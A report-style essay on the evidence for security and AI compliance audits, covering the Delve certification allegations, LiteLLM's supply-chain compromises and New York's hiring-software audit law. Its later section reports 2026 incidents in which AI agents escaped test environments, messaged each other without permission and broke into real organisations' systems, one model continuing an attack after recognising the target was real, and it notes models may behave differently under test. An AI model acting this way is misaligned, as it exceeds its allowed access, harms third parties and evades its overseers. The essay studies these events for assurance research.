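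Certified sites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year, and Edelman argues that this discouraged TRUSTe from raising its standards. But a competing seal, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, though its better result could be chance. If its sites were no better than the rest, there would be about a 7% probability of finding three or fewer untrustworthy ones. A certifier may therefore be able to stay strict even when the firms it certifies pay it. Strictness may have lost BBBOnLine customers, though, as it certified far fewer sites and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

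### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much the payment arrangement matters by changing it for some auditors and not for others. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes their two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. As with SOC 2, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

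Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. The true share was 59%. If every plant they reported really was over the limit, the auditors passed about 88% of the plants that violated it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, a pattern that honest mistakes wouldn't produce.

For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers changed the rules in several ways:

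- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent staff measured some of the same chimneys again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). They made this fairly modest cut because they could no longer count on a false report.

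This is much stronger evidence than anything available on security audits, because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system and measured pollution directly. But they introduced all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show whether the random assignment, the central payment or the repeat measurements accounted for most of the effect. It also compares honest audits with compromised ones rather than with no audits.

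A SOC 2 audit is harder to re-check than a smoke measurement. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney and compare the readings, but a SOC 2 auditor gives an opinion on dozens of controls over many months. Some controls would still be easy to re-check. For example, an independent tester could pick 20 former employees at random, see whether their accounts are closed, and compare the result with the auditor's. Peer review of audit firms doesn't include this kind of test.

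There's also no evidence that SOC 2 auditors misreport anywhere near as often as the auditors in Gujarat did. A plant that exceeded the pollution limit faced penalties from a regulator, so its owner had a strong reason to want a false reading. A SOC 2 report can list some failed tests and still give a favourable opinion, so an auditor can often be honest without losing the client.

### Is a low standard better than none?

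Compliance could still be worthwhile despite these faults. Its defenders usually argue that it gets basic security work funded, makes particular people responsible for it, and sets a minimum standard for companies that would otherwise do nothing.

Organisations devote money and staff to compliance. One that worked with Stevens and colleagues had 10% of its workforce working only on compliance. New York's agency assigned five employees and three consultants to it, and each of the 143 city bodies the agency oversees had its own compliance team. But not all compliance spending goes on security. Preparing for a single inspection of the city's tax data took the compliance team and several technicians about four months, and the study doesn't report how much of that time went on repairs rather than paperwork.

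The evidence on responsibility is less favourable. The grid standard never specified who had to act in the places where Stevens and colleagues found problems. The standard's enforcement body fined the power company Duke Energy $10 million for 127 violations, and named confusion over who was responsible for which tasks as a key cause. Cyber Essentials does better because a director or board member must sign the declaration, but the signature doesn't identify who installs the updates.

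The argument that certification enforces a minimum level of security has the best support. The flawed shop had to fix between 3 and 21 problems to get its certificate, depending on the scanner. Even to pass the weakest scanner, it had to set a password on its database, which had none. TRUSTe's programme was lenient, but if its figures are right, every member had to change something. Among hospitals with no measured security spending, Kwon and Johnson found a lower breach rate under legal pressure. This also suggests that requirements enforce a minimum, though the law may not be the cause.

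The rise in NHS scores from 50% to 63% also fits the argument, but the shock of WannaCry may have contributed more to it than the inspections did. The flawed shop is the clearest evidence because the researchers changed only what was needed to pass the scans. It shows that certification removes some weaknesses from a company that starts with many. Nobody attacked the shop, so it can't show how many incidents that would prevent.

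A minimum standard can also discourage companies from doing more than it requires. The grid expert told Stevens and colleagues that power companies can be fined for violations they find and report themselves, so a company that looks harder for weaknesses risks more fines. He suggested dropping those fines, which wouldn't make the required controls stricter but would remove a reason to avoid looking.

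Many organisations go further than compliance requires. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Above and Beyond*, surveyed 40 security professionals in American essential services such as health care and finance. Only 10 thought compliance programmes were enough to establish even baseline security, and 37 said their organisations had added other measures. Common additions included multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection and response, two of the controls that insurers ask about. Organisations often added them after an incident.

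That is a poor verdict on the minimum the standards set, from people who know them well. But the researchers recruited these respondents partly through personal contacts, and all of them worked at organisations that already employed someone to think about security. The companies that a minimum standard is mainly meant to help often have no such person, so a survey like this would miss them.

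## What does the Delve case show about automated compliance?

Delve, a San Francisco company that Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded in 2023, promised to get start-ups a security certificate in days instead of months. It was valued at $300 million, according to *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software. In March 2026, a group of anonymous customers accused Delve of fabricating evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. Delve denies this.

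### The leak and the accusations

Late in December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's customers. The sender warned that anyone could open a Delve spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports, and called the reports fraudulent. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, reprints the reply that Kaushik, the chief executive, sent a few days later. He wrote that "human error" had made public a document containing "links to draft audit reports". He called the email's claims false and assured customers that their reports were valid.

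Delve doesn't dispute that the spreadsheet and the drafts existed. Delve, which sells security compliance, had exposed its customers' files through a sharing setting, and Kaushik promised to tighten the default.

DeepDelver is the pseudonym of people at several Delve customers who pooled what they knew. They published their investigation on 18 March 2026, according to Sherry, a reporter at the business magazine Inc. They allege that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place and marked training and laptop checks as complete for employees who had done neither. They also allege that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, and that Accorp, Delve's main SOC 2 auditor, signed whatever it received.

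According to TechInformed, Delve replied on 20 March that it doesn't conduct audits and that only independent, licensed auditors issue final reports. Customers could use an auditor from Delve's network or bring their own. Four days later, Delve offered its customers free new audits and penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a company's systems. Delve might have made that offer because it knew the old audits were bad, or because it was confident in them and wanted to calm its customers. The results would be more informative than the offer, especially for customers who chose their own auditor.

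Development Corporate reports that Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve. According to DeepDelver, the leaked spreadsheet was titled "Ongoing Accorp audits", which is hard to reconcile with that denial unless Accorp meant only that neither company owns the other.

DeepDelver later published more material, including a video and Slack messages that it says show Delve faking evidence (Briefly, *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'*). Development Corporate describes one screenshot of an internal tool called "Selin's Report Generator", apparently named after Kocalar.

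Delve and Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, separated in early April. Y Combinator removed Delve's profile from its directory, according to Infinity Compliance. Kocalar described this as "parting ways", while The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, calls it a removal. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Kaushik said the posts relied on fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots and data taken out of context.

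If someone stole internal data, that could be a crime, but it wouldn't make the documents false. Cherry-picking is a better objection to the screenshots, but it applies less to DeepDelver's most important numbers, which cover every SOC 2 report in the leak.

### The same sentence in 493 reports

The leak contained 575 files. DeepDelver counted 81 ISO/IEC 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of which were Type II. DeepDelver searched the reports for particular phrases and compared the public trust pages of Delve customers that listed only SOC 2.

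| What DeepDelver looked for | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| A sentence about software that scans devices automatically | 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports |
| An ungrammatical sentence about security policies | 492 of 494 SOC 2 reports |
| The same conclusions about four controls that the auditor "could not" test | 259 of 259 Type II reports |
| The same list of 51 controls | 321 of 322 trust pages |

Shared templates could be an innocent explanation for much of this. The AICPA prescribes the structure of a SOC 2 report, other platforms also supply standard policies, and two young software firms that use the same cloud service may need nearly the same controls. An auditor can reasonably test the same control the same way at every client, and a typo in a shared template will appear in every report made from it.

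Shared wording is a problem when it is false, as it was for DeepDelver's own company. The standard description mentioned automatic laptop scanning, but the company had no software that did this. Its employees changed the settings by hand and uploaded screenshots. The trust page also listed a penetration test that the company never had. Customers could publish that page, with every control marked as complete, before they had done any work.

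The identical conclusions in the Type II reports are harder to explain. Each report states that the auditor couldn't test the response to security incidents because "there no security incidents", with the same word missing each time. That could still be true. About 3% of British businesses have a cyber crime other than phishing in a year, or roughly 0.75% in three months, the usual period in these reports according to DeepDelver. At that rate, the chance that none of 259 independent companies had one is

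$$(1 - 0.0075)^{259} \approx 14\%$$

But each report states that no customer left during the period, so the auditor couldn't test whether the company deletes a former customer's data. Even if 95% of start-ups lose no customers in three months, the chance that none of the 259 lost one is about 1 in 600,000. The reports also state that none of the companies significantly changed its key staff or their responsibilities, which would be odd even for a dozen start-ups.

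The fourth conclusion doesn't match its control, which is that the company has cyber insurance. An auditor can check this by asking for the policy, but the conclusion gives the absence of cyber incidents as the reason for not testing it. All 259 reports contain this mistake, and an auditor who read a finished report carefully should have noticed it.

### Conclusions before the evidence

The most damaging evidence comes from unfinished drafts. According to DeepDelver, some already contained the auditor's opinion, the tests and the results when the customer still had to add a description of the company, a network diagram, an organisation chart and a signature.

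A template can include a test in advance, such as "check whether former employees still have access", but it can't properly include the result because nobody has run the test yet. The auditor also can't judge whether the company's description of its system is accurate before the company has written it.

Some entries in the spreadsheet appear to be Delve's own trials of the software. In one, someone had entered "g" as the company's name, and the resulting document included an independent auditor's report on "g". Another draft had the cover of a different audit firm, Accorian, but still had Accorp's licence number under the opinion. These mistakes suggest that software produced the auditor's section automatically.

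There is an innocent explanation for this too. The software might fill in a passing result for each control, and the auditor might then test the controls and correct the draft where a test fails. According to DeepDelver, Delve told one customer that the draft was only a starting point. This wouldn't be fraud, but it would be a bad way to audit, since it's easier to leave a drafted result alone than to write one.

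If auditors worked that way, some final reports should differ from their drafts. DeepDelver compared the two for Ziina and Cluely, and reports that for Ziina the only difference was Accorp's digital signature. It says the same of all the other reports, but names only these two companies. If auditors had corrected 20% of the drafts, two randomly chosen reports would both be unchanged 64% of the time. Comparing 50 drafts with their final reports would be a much better test, and customers who kept both could supply them.

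The documents are good evidence that someone prepared the conclusions in advance, but even a perfect match wouldn't prove that auditors signed without checking the evidence. An auditor could test every control, find no faults and sign without changing a word. The 259 sets of implausible conclusions support the inference that auditors didn't check, as does DeepDelver's account of its own company, whose report described daily backups and regular board meetings that didn't exist. That account depends on the word of an anonymous customer.

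The case also provides little evidence about the hourly tests that platforms such as Vanta run. DeepDelver counted only 14 Delve integrations that connected to another system and more than 100 that were forms for typing answers and uploading screenshots. If that count is right, Delve mostly automated paperwork and did little automated testing.

Companies that bought from Delve's customers could have caught some of the faults. Accorp's Type II reports were presented as covering all five SOC 2 subjects, including privacy and availability, but contained tests only for security. Anyone who compared the audited company's assertion with the list of tests could have seen this. DeepDelver writes that many large buyers never opened its company's report. Others asked for proof, such as the penetration test, and the company lost several deals because it had none.

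According to WeMoral, the peer review body of the AICPA, the accountants' professional association, responded by telling reviewers to flag identical risk assessments and tests at different clients. This check is sensible and easy, because a reviewer can compare an audit firm's files without visiting any clients. It should catch 259 identical conclusions. But a language model could word the same invented conclusion in 259 different ways within minutes, so the check mainly catches careless copying.

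### Malware in LiteLLM's releases

One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, which makes an open-source program for using more than 100 AI models through one interface. LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001 certification. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the certifications.

On 24 March 2026, the day Delve offered new audits, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python packages. The malware collected passwords and keys from the computers it ran on. It was available for about 40 minutes, and a bug in it caused a crash that revealed it. At the end of March, people and automated systems were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day. At that rate, there would be nearly 100,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many may have been of older versions.

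The attackers got in through Trivy, a program that LiteLLM used to scan its own software for vulnerabilities. They had put malicious code into Trivy five days earlier. LiteLLM named three weaknesses that made the damage worse:

- It hadn't fixed which version of Trivy to use, so its systems could pick up a new one that nobody had checked.
- The permanent passwords for publishing releases were stored in the settings of its *release pipeline*, the automated system that builds and publishes new versions.
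- Different tasks in the pipeline shared one environment.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* says customers who used the official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, were safe because the image used preset versions of its components.

Vulnerability scanning usually counts in a company's favour in an audit. LiteLLM would have passed a test that only checked whether it had a scanner, even though attackers got in through that scanner.

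The damage spread to LiteLLM's users. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, had confirmed a breach. People whose data Mercor held then sued. According to Kaizen, one complaint also names Delve and BerriAI, the company that makes LiteLLM. WeMoral dates a class action naming Delve to 21 April, the same day that the law firm Hausfeld filed one in the federal court for Northern California (*Mercor Data Breach*). Other plaintiffs did not name Delve, including those in a 1 April suit that ComplianceHub.Wiki describes as targeting Mercor alone.

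To hold Delve responsible for the breach, the plaintiffs would presumably have to show that an honest audit would have prevented it, which is far from obvious. None of these accounts mentions a criminal charge or a regulator's finding against Delve.

### A new certificate and a second compromise

On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would renew both certifications with Vanta's software and look for independent auditors, according to Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta*. It also rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks.

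LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announced the result, a new SOC 2 Type II report. The post says an independent auditor validated the result but doesn't name the auditor. LiteLLM's list of its posts, LiteLLM (2026), dates the announcement to 8 September. The status of LiteLLM's ISO/IEC 27001 certification is less clear, because the post says that the report "completes the recertification" announced in March but mentions only SOC 2.

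On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline published another malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the release to 27 May, when someone put a file containing a master key in a public code repository. The key gave access to an experimental tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

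The attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. The experimental tool contained a token, which works like a password for software. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and gave full access to every repository. It didn't require a second login factor because the owner had already passed that step when creating it. The attacker then used the token to steal tokens from two engineers.

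LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. That week, it had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, so any engineer could start one and any other engineer could approve it. The attackers redirected the pipeline to malicious code, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve the packages.

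Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the stricter rule anyway with the owner's token. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens mainly to avoid attention. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about 1 hour 40 minutes, longer than in March. This time it also reached the Docker images, which stayed up for 2 hours 40 minutes while LiteLLM woke the people who could remove them.

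### Would a sound audit have found the faults?

SOC 2 covers all of these subjects in general terms, but an auditor might not have found the faults. That would depend largely on what LiteLLM had promised and what its report covered.

| What failed | What a SOC 2 auditor might examine | Would a sound audit have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| March: no fixed version of Trivy | How the company manages suppliers and outside software | Only if the company's controls required fixed versions |
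| March: permanent passwords in a shared pipeline | Who and what can use important passwords | Probably, if the auditor looked inside the pipeline |
| October: exposed master key still worked | Whether staff resolved a sample of incidents | Possibly, if the exposure was in the incident log |
| October: owner's token in an experimental tool | Whether access is limited to what each role needs | Probably not, if the tool was out of scope |
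| October: weaker approval for releases | Whether someone approved a sample of changes | No, because LiteLLM changed the rule after the report |

The master key is the best candidate. It had been exposed for 104 days when LiteLLM announced its new report. If the incident log had 40 entries and the auditor sampled 10, the auditor would have a one-in-four chance of picking this one. The auditor would then need evidence that the key no longer worked. A closed ticket wouldn't be enough, since the staff may have believed they had disabled the key. The audit period may also have ended before 27 May.

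A compliance platform might not have done any better. A check that the GitHub owner had two-factor authentication would have passed, even though the stolen token bypassed that protection. A platform that monitored the repository's settings could have detected when the attacker turned off the restrictions there. But an alert would have helped only if it came before the release and someone responded before 4:40 a.m. in California.

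In the earlier formula, the master key failure falls under *f*, the chance that someone fixes a lapse in time. LiteLLM found the exposed key quickly, so it didn't need faster detection. It needed a way to keep the task of disabling the key open until the key stopped working. A compliance platform could do this with a deadline and a test that tries the key, provided someone had entered the key into the platform.

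LiteLLM had one compromise under Delve's certificate and one under its replacement, but this doesn't show that changing platforms made no difference. As with Canvas, a single company can't show how often certified companies have incidents. LiteLLM may have become a more attractive target after March, and its new controls may have stopped other attacks. We also can't conclude that Delve's work caused the first compromise, since an honest auditor could have missed the Trivy problem.

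Delve's other customers could provide better evidence. If DeepDelver is right, these hundreds of companies received certificates without real audits, a situation researchers could not ethically create. Comparing them with similar start-ups that had real audits would help show what an audit adds beyond the certificate.

If yearly incident rates were 3% without a real audit and 1.5% with one, a one-year study with 500 companies in each group would have only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. Delve claims on its website to have more than 1,500 customers, and groups of 1,500 would be almost large enough for the usual 80% chance. But companies that chose to get a certificate within days may have cared less about security to begin with, so the comparison would probably make real audits look more effective than they are.

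## What do AI compliance products check, and is there evidence that they work?

In *AI assurance*, outsiders or software check claims about an AI system's safety, security, fairness or legal compliance. Different products examine how a company manages its AI, how it protects a model from attackers, how the model behaves in tests, or whether the company has the documents that a law requires.

No published study seems to compare AI incidents at organisations that use any of these products with incidents at similar organisations that don't. The closest field evidence concerns a New York City law on hiring software, and mostly shows that few employers publish the audits the law requires.

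### One hiring tool, four kinds of check

If a large employer wants proof that software for scoring job applicants is safe and fair, the company selling it could offer four kinds.

A company that uses an AI scoring tool could get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, which works much like ISO/IEC 27001. *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024), from the certification body Schellman, lists requirements on subjects such as leadership, planning and support. One requirement is to assess how an AI system could affect people. The evidence would be a written assessment of the scoring tool, with a date and the name of whoever approved it. A compliance platform can store that document and remind someone to update it.

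The auditor then judges whether the company's management system meets the standard. According to Anaplan, a certified software company, the certificate doesn't cover any single product or model. The audited company could pass even if its own assessment concluded that the tool could disadvantage women, as long as it had followed a suitable process for dealing with that risk.

HITRUST's AI security certificate covers the security of AI systems already in use. For the hiring tool, one relevant control would be that only authorised staff can change the model. An outside assessor examines the evidence and submits the results to HITRUST, whose software runs more than 220 automated checks on every submission. These checks look for errors and omissions in the assessor's file, and don't test the AI system. In 2025, HITRUST sent 14.2% of all submissions back to the assessors. A certificate would give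 the employer some reason to think outsiders can't tamper with applicants' scores, but no reason to think the scores are fair.

Test suites examine what a model does. COMPL-AI, from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, turns the EU AI Act's broad requirements into tests of language models. For example, the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, so COMPL-AI checks, among other things, whether a model still answers correctly when the question contains typing errors, and gives a score between 0 and 1. Its makers had to decide what counts as robust, and a regulator might disagree.

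Under AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, an auditor reviews a company's safeguards, and testers regularly try to make its agent misbehave. The company behind the standard, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for AI agents, so it has a financial reason to learn which agents cause losses. It doesn't seem to have published a comparison of losses with and without the certificate.

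*AgentFairBench* (2026) is a more relevant test for the hiring tool. It gives AI agents invented profiles with names that suggest different groups and measures whether the name changes the agent's decision or score. The paper calls the test "a pre-deployment screen, not a compliance audit" and a pass "necessary rather than sufficient". A compliance audit would use the employer's own applicants, who may differ from the invented ones in ways that affect the result.

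Finally, the company could help the employer with legal paperwork. New York City requires employers to notify applicants when they use certain hiring software. The notice is the evidence, and a checker can confirm that it exists. Software that drafts the notice saves time but doesn't change who gets an interview.

### What 97% coverage measures

HITRUST reports that its AI certificate covers more than 97% of the AI attack techniques it observed in early 2026. According to TechIntelPro's *HITRUST Q1 2026 Report Highlights Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026), HITRUST reviewed 259 breaches and nearly 400,000 indicators of attack. It classified them using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and ATLAS, a similar one for attacks on AI systems.

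A technique presumably counts as covered if at least one of the certificate's requirements addresses it:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{observed techniques that a requirement addresses}}{\text{all observed techniques}}$$

The 97% figure does not depend on what happens at certified organisations. HITRUST could have calculated it before certifying anyone, and it would stay the same if every certified organisation had a breach next year.

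A certificate can address most attack techniques even if certified organisations stop fewer than half of attacks. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers use 100 techniques and the certificate addresses 97 of them, but the other three account for 20% of attacks. If the relevant control is in place and works in half of the remaining attacks, certified organisations would stop 40% of all attacks (0.8 × 0.5).

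HITRUST's figures for its other certificates also suggest that coverage isn't the share of attacks prevented. The e1, i1 and r2 certificates all have between 98.19% and 100% coverage, although r2 is much more demanding than e1. If coverage were the share of attacks prevented, moving from e1 to r2 would stop at most another 1.8% of attacks, and few organisations would have a good reason to pay for r2. The extra requirements probably help in ways that coverage doesn't measure, for example by making controls more likely to work.

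The study of Cyber Essentials and 200 software vulnerabilities had a similar limit, though it considered whether each control would work against each vulnerability. Coverage is still useful to HITRUST, because a technique with no matching requirement shows where the certificate needs an update. The breach-free rate in the same press release measures outcomes, but it covers all of HITRUST's certified environments, not just those with the AI certificate.

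### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses a covered hiring tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish the results and notify applicants. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*:

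$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the group selected most often}}$$

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that number, though the employer may be breaking other laws.

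A tool can also make unfair decisions when its ratio is perfect. Suppose a tester gives the tool 100 pairs of CVs, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The tool accepts both in 40 pairs, rejects both in 40, accepts only the man in 10 and only the woman in 10. Each sex has a selection rate of 50%, so the ratio is 1, but the name decided the outcome in a fifth of the pairs. *AgentFairBench* counts the pairs with different outcomes separately. It also measures whether one group gets lower scores even when the decisions are equal.

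Vendors already automate the New York audits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool their company, Eticas.ai, built and list problems with the data and the impact ratio. The company benefits from demand for these audits, so its criticism of them is fairly credible. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the hiring software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two honest auditors might reach different conclusions about the same software.

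In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover their use. It covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one of them would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

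The law also gives employers a reason not to publish their results. The researchers calculate that an employer would pay at most $547,500 for a year of daily violations. A discrimination case can cost much more, and publishing a ratio of 0.5 could help someone bring one.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but this may reflect which employers published their results rather than how fair the tools were. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and half get a ratio below 0.8 for some group. If 80% of employers with good results publish them, but only 10% of those with bad results do, the public sees 40 good audits and 5 bad ones. About 89% of the published audits are good, compared with 50% of all the audits.

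The New York State Comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", partly because the city's own compliance reviews were inaccurate (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Among 32 companies, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one potential violation, and the comptroller's staff found 17 (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

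The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The students had run into the same problem from outside. Even the comptroller's 17 cases are only potential violations.

None of these numbers measures discrimination. Wright and colleagues write that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced it, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The law was meant partly to let applicants avoid biased tools, and to give employers and vendors a reason to make their tools fairer. But job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which summarises the same study. Applicants who don't see the audits can't put much pressure on employers through their choices.

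### Were the 2026 agent incidents in scope?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems in six runs, the earliest from April.

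Both companies held several certificates at the time:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001 | Yes, for named products such as ChatGPT Enterprise and the API | Yes, for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Listed without a date, for "consumer and business AI products and models" | Yes, but its announcement doesn't state the scope |
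| Where the incidents began | Internal research systems | Test environments of an outside partner |
| Were customers' data involved? | No, according to OpenAI | The test systems had no access to them, according to Anthropic |

The security certificates almost certainly didn't cover the systems where the incidents began. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated a week after the disclosure, lists eight enterprise products but no research or test systems. OpenAI's original ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, according to a notice on its trust portal.

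Anthropic lists its certificates in an article about its commercial products. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) reports that Claude's enterprise service and API are in a production environment assessed for SOC 2 Type II. Anthropic ran the tests on separate infrastructure.

That separation is good security and probably helped protect customers' data. But it also gave the SOC 2 auditors little reason to examine the places where both companies ran powerful models with reduced safeguards. Customers would have been right to rely on the SOC 2 scopes to judge whether their own data were safe, but those scopes didn't help Hugging Face, the company affected.

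It is harder to say whether ISO/IEC 42001 applied. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page describes a scope that includes models but doesn't give the date the company got the certificate. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, so it may have been outside that scope, but another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Anthropic (2025) said its certificate validated "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended", which sounds relevant. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms that Anthropic has the certificate but doesn't describe what it covers.

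Some of the failures were the sort that a management system should prevent. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and tests resumed. OpenAI's monitoring didn't issue an alert until 19 July. At Anthropic, the problem started with a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, about whether the test machines could reach the internet.

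As with the security certificates, it's easier for an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor to establish that a control exists than that it works. The auditor can check that a company has procedures for reporting concerns and managing suppliers, but is much less likely to find out whether a particular warning would reach the right person, or whether anyone has tested a supposedly offline machine by trying to open a web page on it.

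The incidents at two certified companies show that a buyer has to read the scope of an AI lab's certificates before treating them as evidence about its research systems. They don't show that the certificate is useless, for the same reason the Canvas breach didn't.

### What carries over from information security?

Selection effects will probably be just as big a problem for AI certificates. In New York, employers can also introduce a selection effect by deciding whether to publish an audit after seeing it.

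New York employers also hire and pay their own auditors, as the industrial plants in Gujarat did, although the auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* cites an academic study in which Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each produced about 20% of the published audits and BABL AI about 16%. An auditor known for finding low ratios could lose clients to the others. The temptation to misreport may be weaker than in Gujarat, though, because the city sets no minimum ratio and an employer that dislikes an honest result can choose not to post it.

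There are also important differences between an AI model and a company's network.

One problem with certification is that companies replace models often, and a new model may behave differently in the same situation. The three Claude models in Anthropic's incidents behaved differently from one another. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued its attack. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The newest model, an internal one, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that this wasn't a controlled comparison. The newest model behaved best here, but the next could be worse, so a certificate based on tests of one model would give little assurance about its successor.

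Another difference is that a model's behaviour in a test may not predict its behaviour in use. If a tester finds that a former employee's account is closed, it's closed for everyone. But Claude's behaviour depended partly on being told that it was in a simulation without internet access, which led it to treat real companies' systems as part of the exercise. A model might likewise treat a compliance test as an exercise and act differently in use. A test can also make a product look more dangerous than it is if it leaves out the product's safeguards. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards on its released models, which it says would have blocked the behaviour.

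Rare behaviour is especially hard to test for. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a suite of 1,000 runs would have only about a 4% chance of producing even one such case:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{6}{141{,}006}\right)^{1000} \approx 4\%$$

Reaching a 95% chance would take about 70,000 runs. The true rate would also depend on the tasks. In the test behind the OpenAI incident, none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. A test suite containing only tasks with known solutions could have missed the problem, however many times someone ran it.

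Harm from AI is also less clearly defined than a data breach. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the Anthropic incidents to AI systems malfunctioning because test environments were misconfigured. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the model did roughly what it was asked to do. A researcher counting AI failures could reasonably include them or leave them out.

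The same difficulty affects fairness audits. Established audits measure gaps between groups, mostly in high-stakes settings such as hiring. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) samples everyday activities instead, and examines whether the larger gaps are also the ones people consider more important. If they aren't, a company could improve its audit results while doing little about the harms people care about most.

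### Testing every new version

Frequent change is also the best argument for automating AI assurance. Suppose a company releases a new version of its hiring tool every month, and each version has a 5% chance of introducing a serious bias. A yearly audit tests one version out of twelve. The chance that at least one of the other eleven introduces such a bias is

$$1 - 0.95^{11} \approx 43\%$$

Software could test each version before release, at far less cost than twelve manual audits. This would close a gap of many months, whereas checking a company's settings hourly instead of daily brought almost no benefit in the earlier example.

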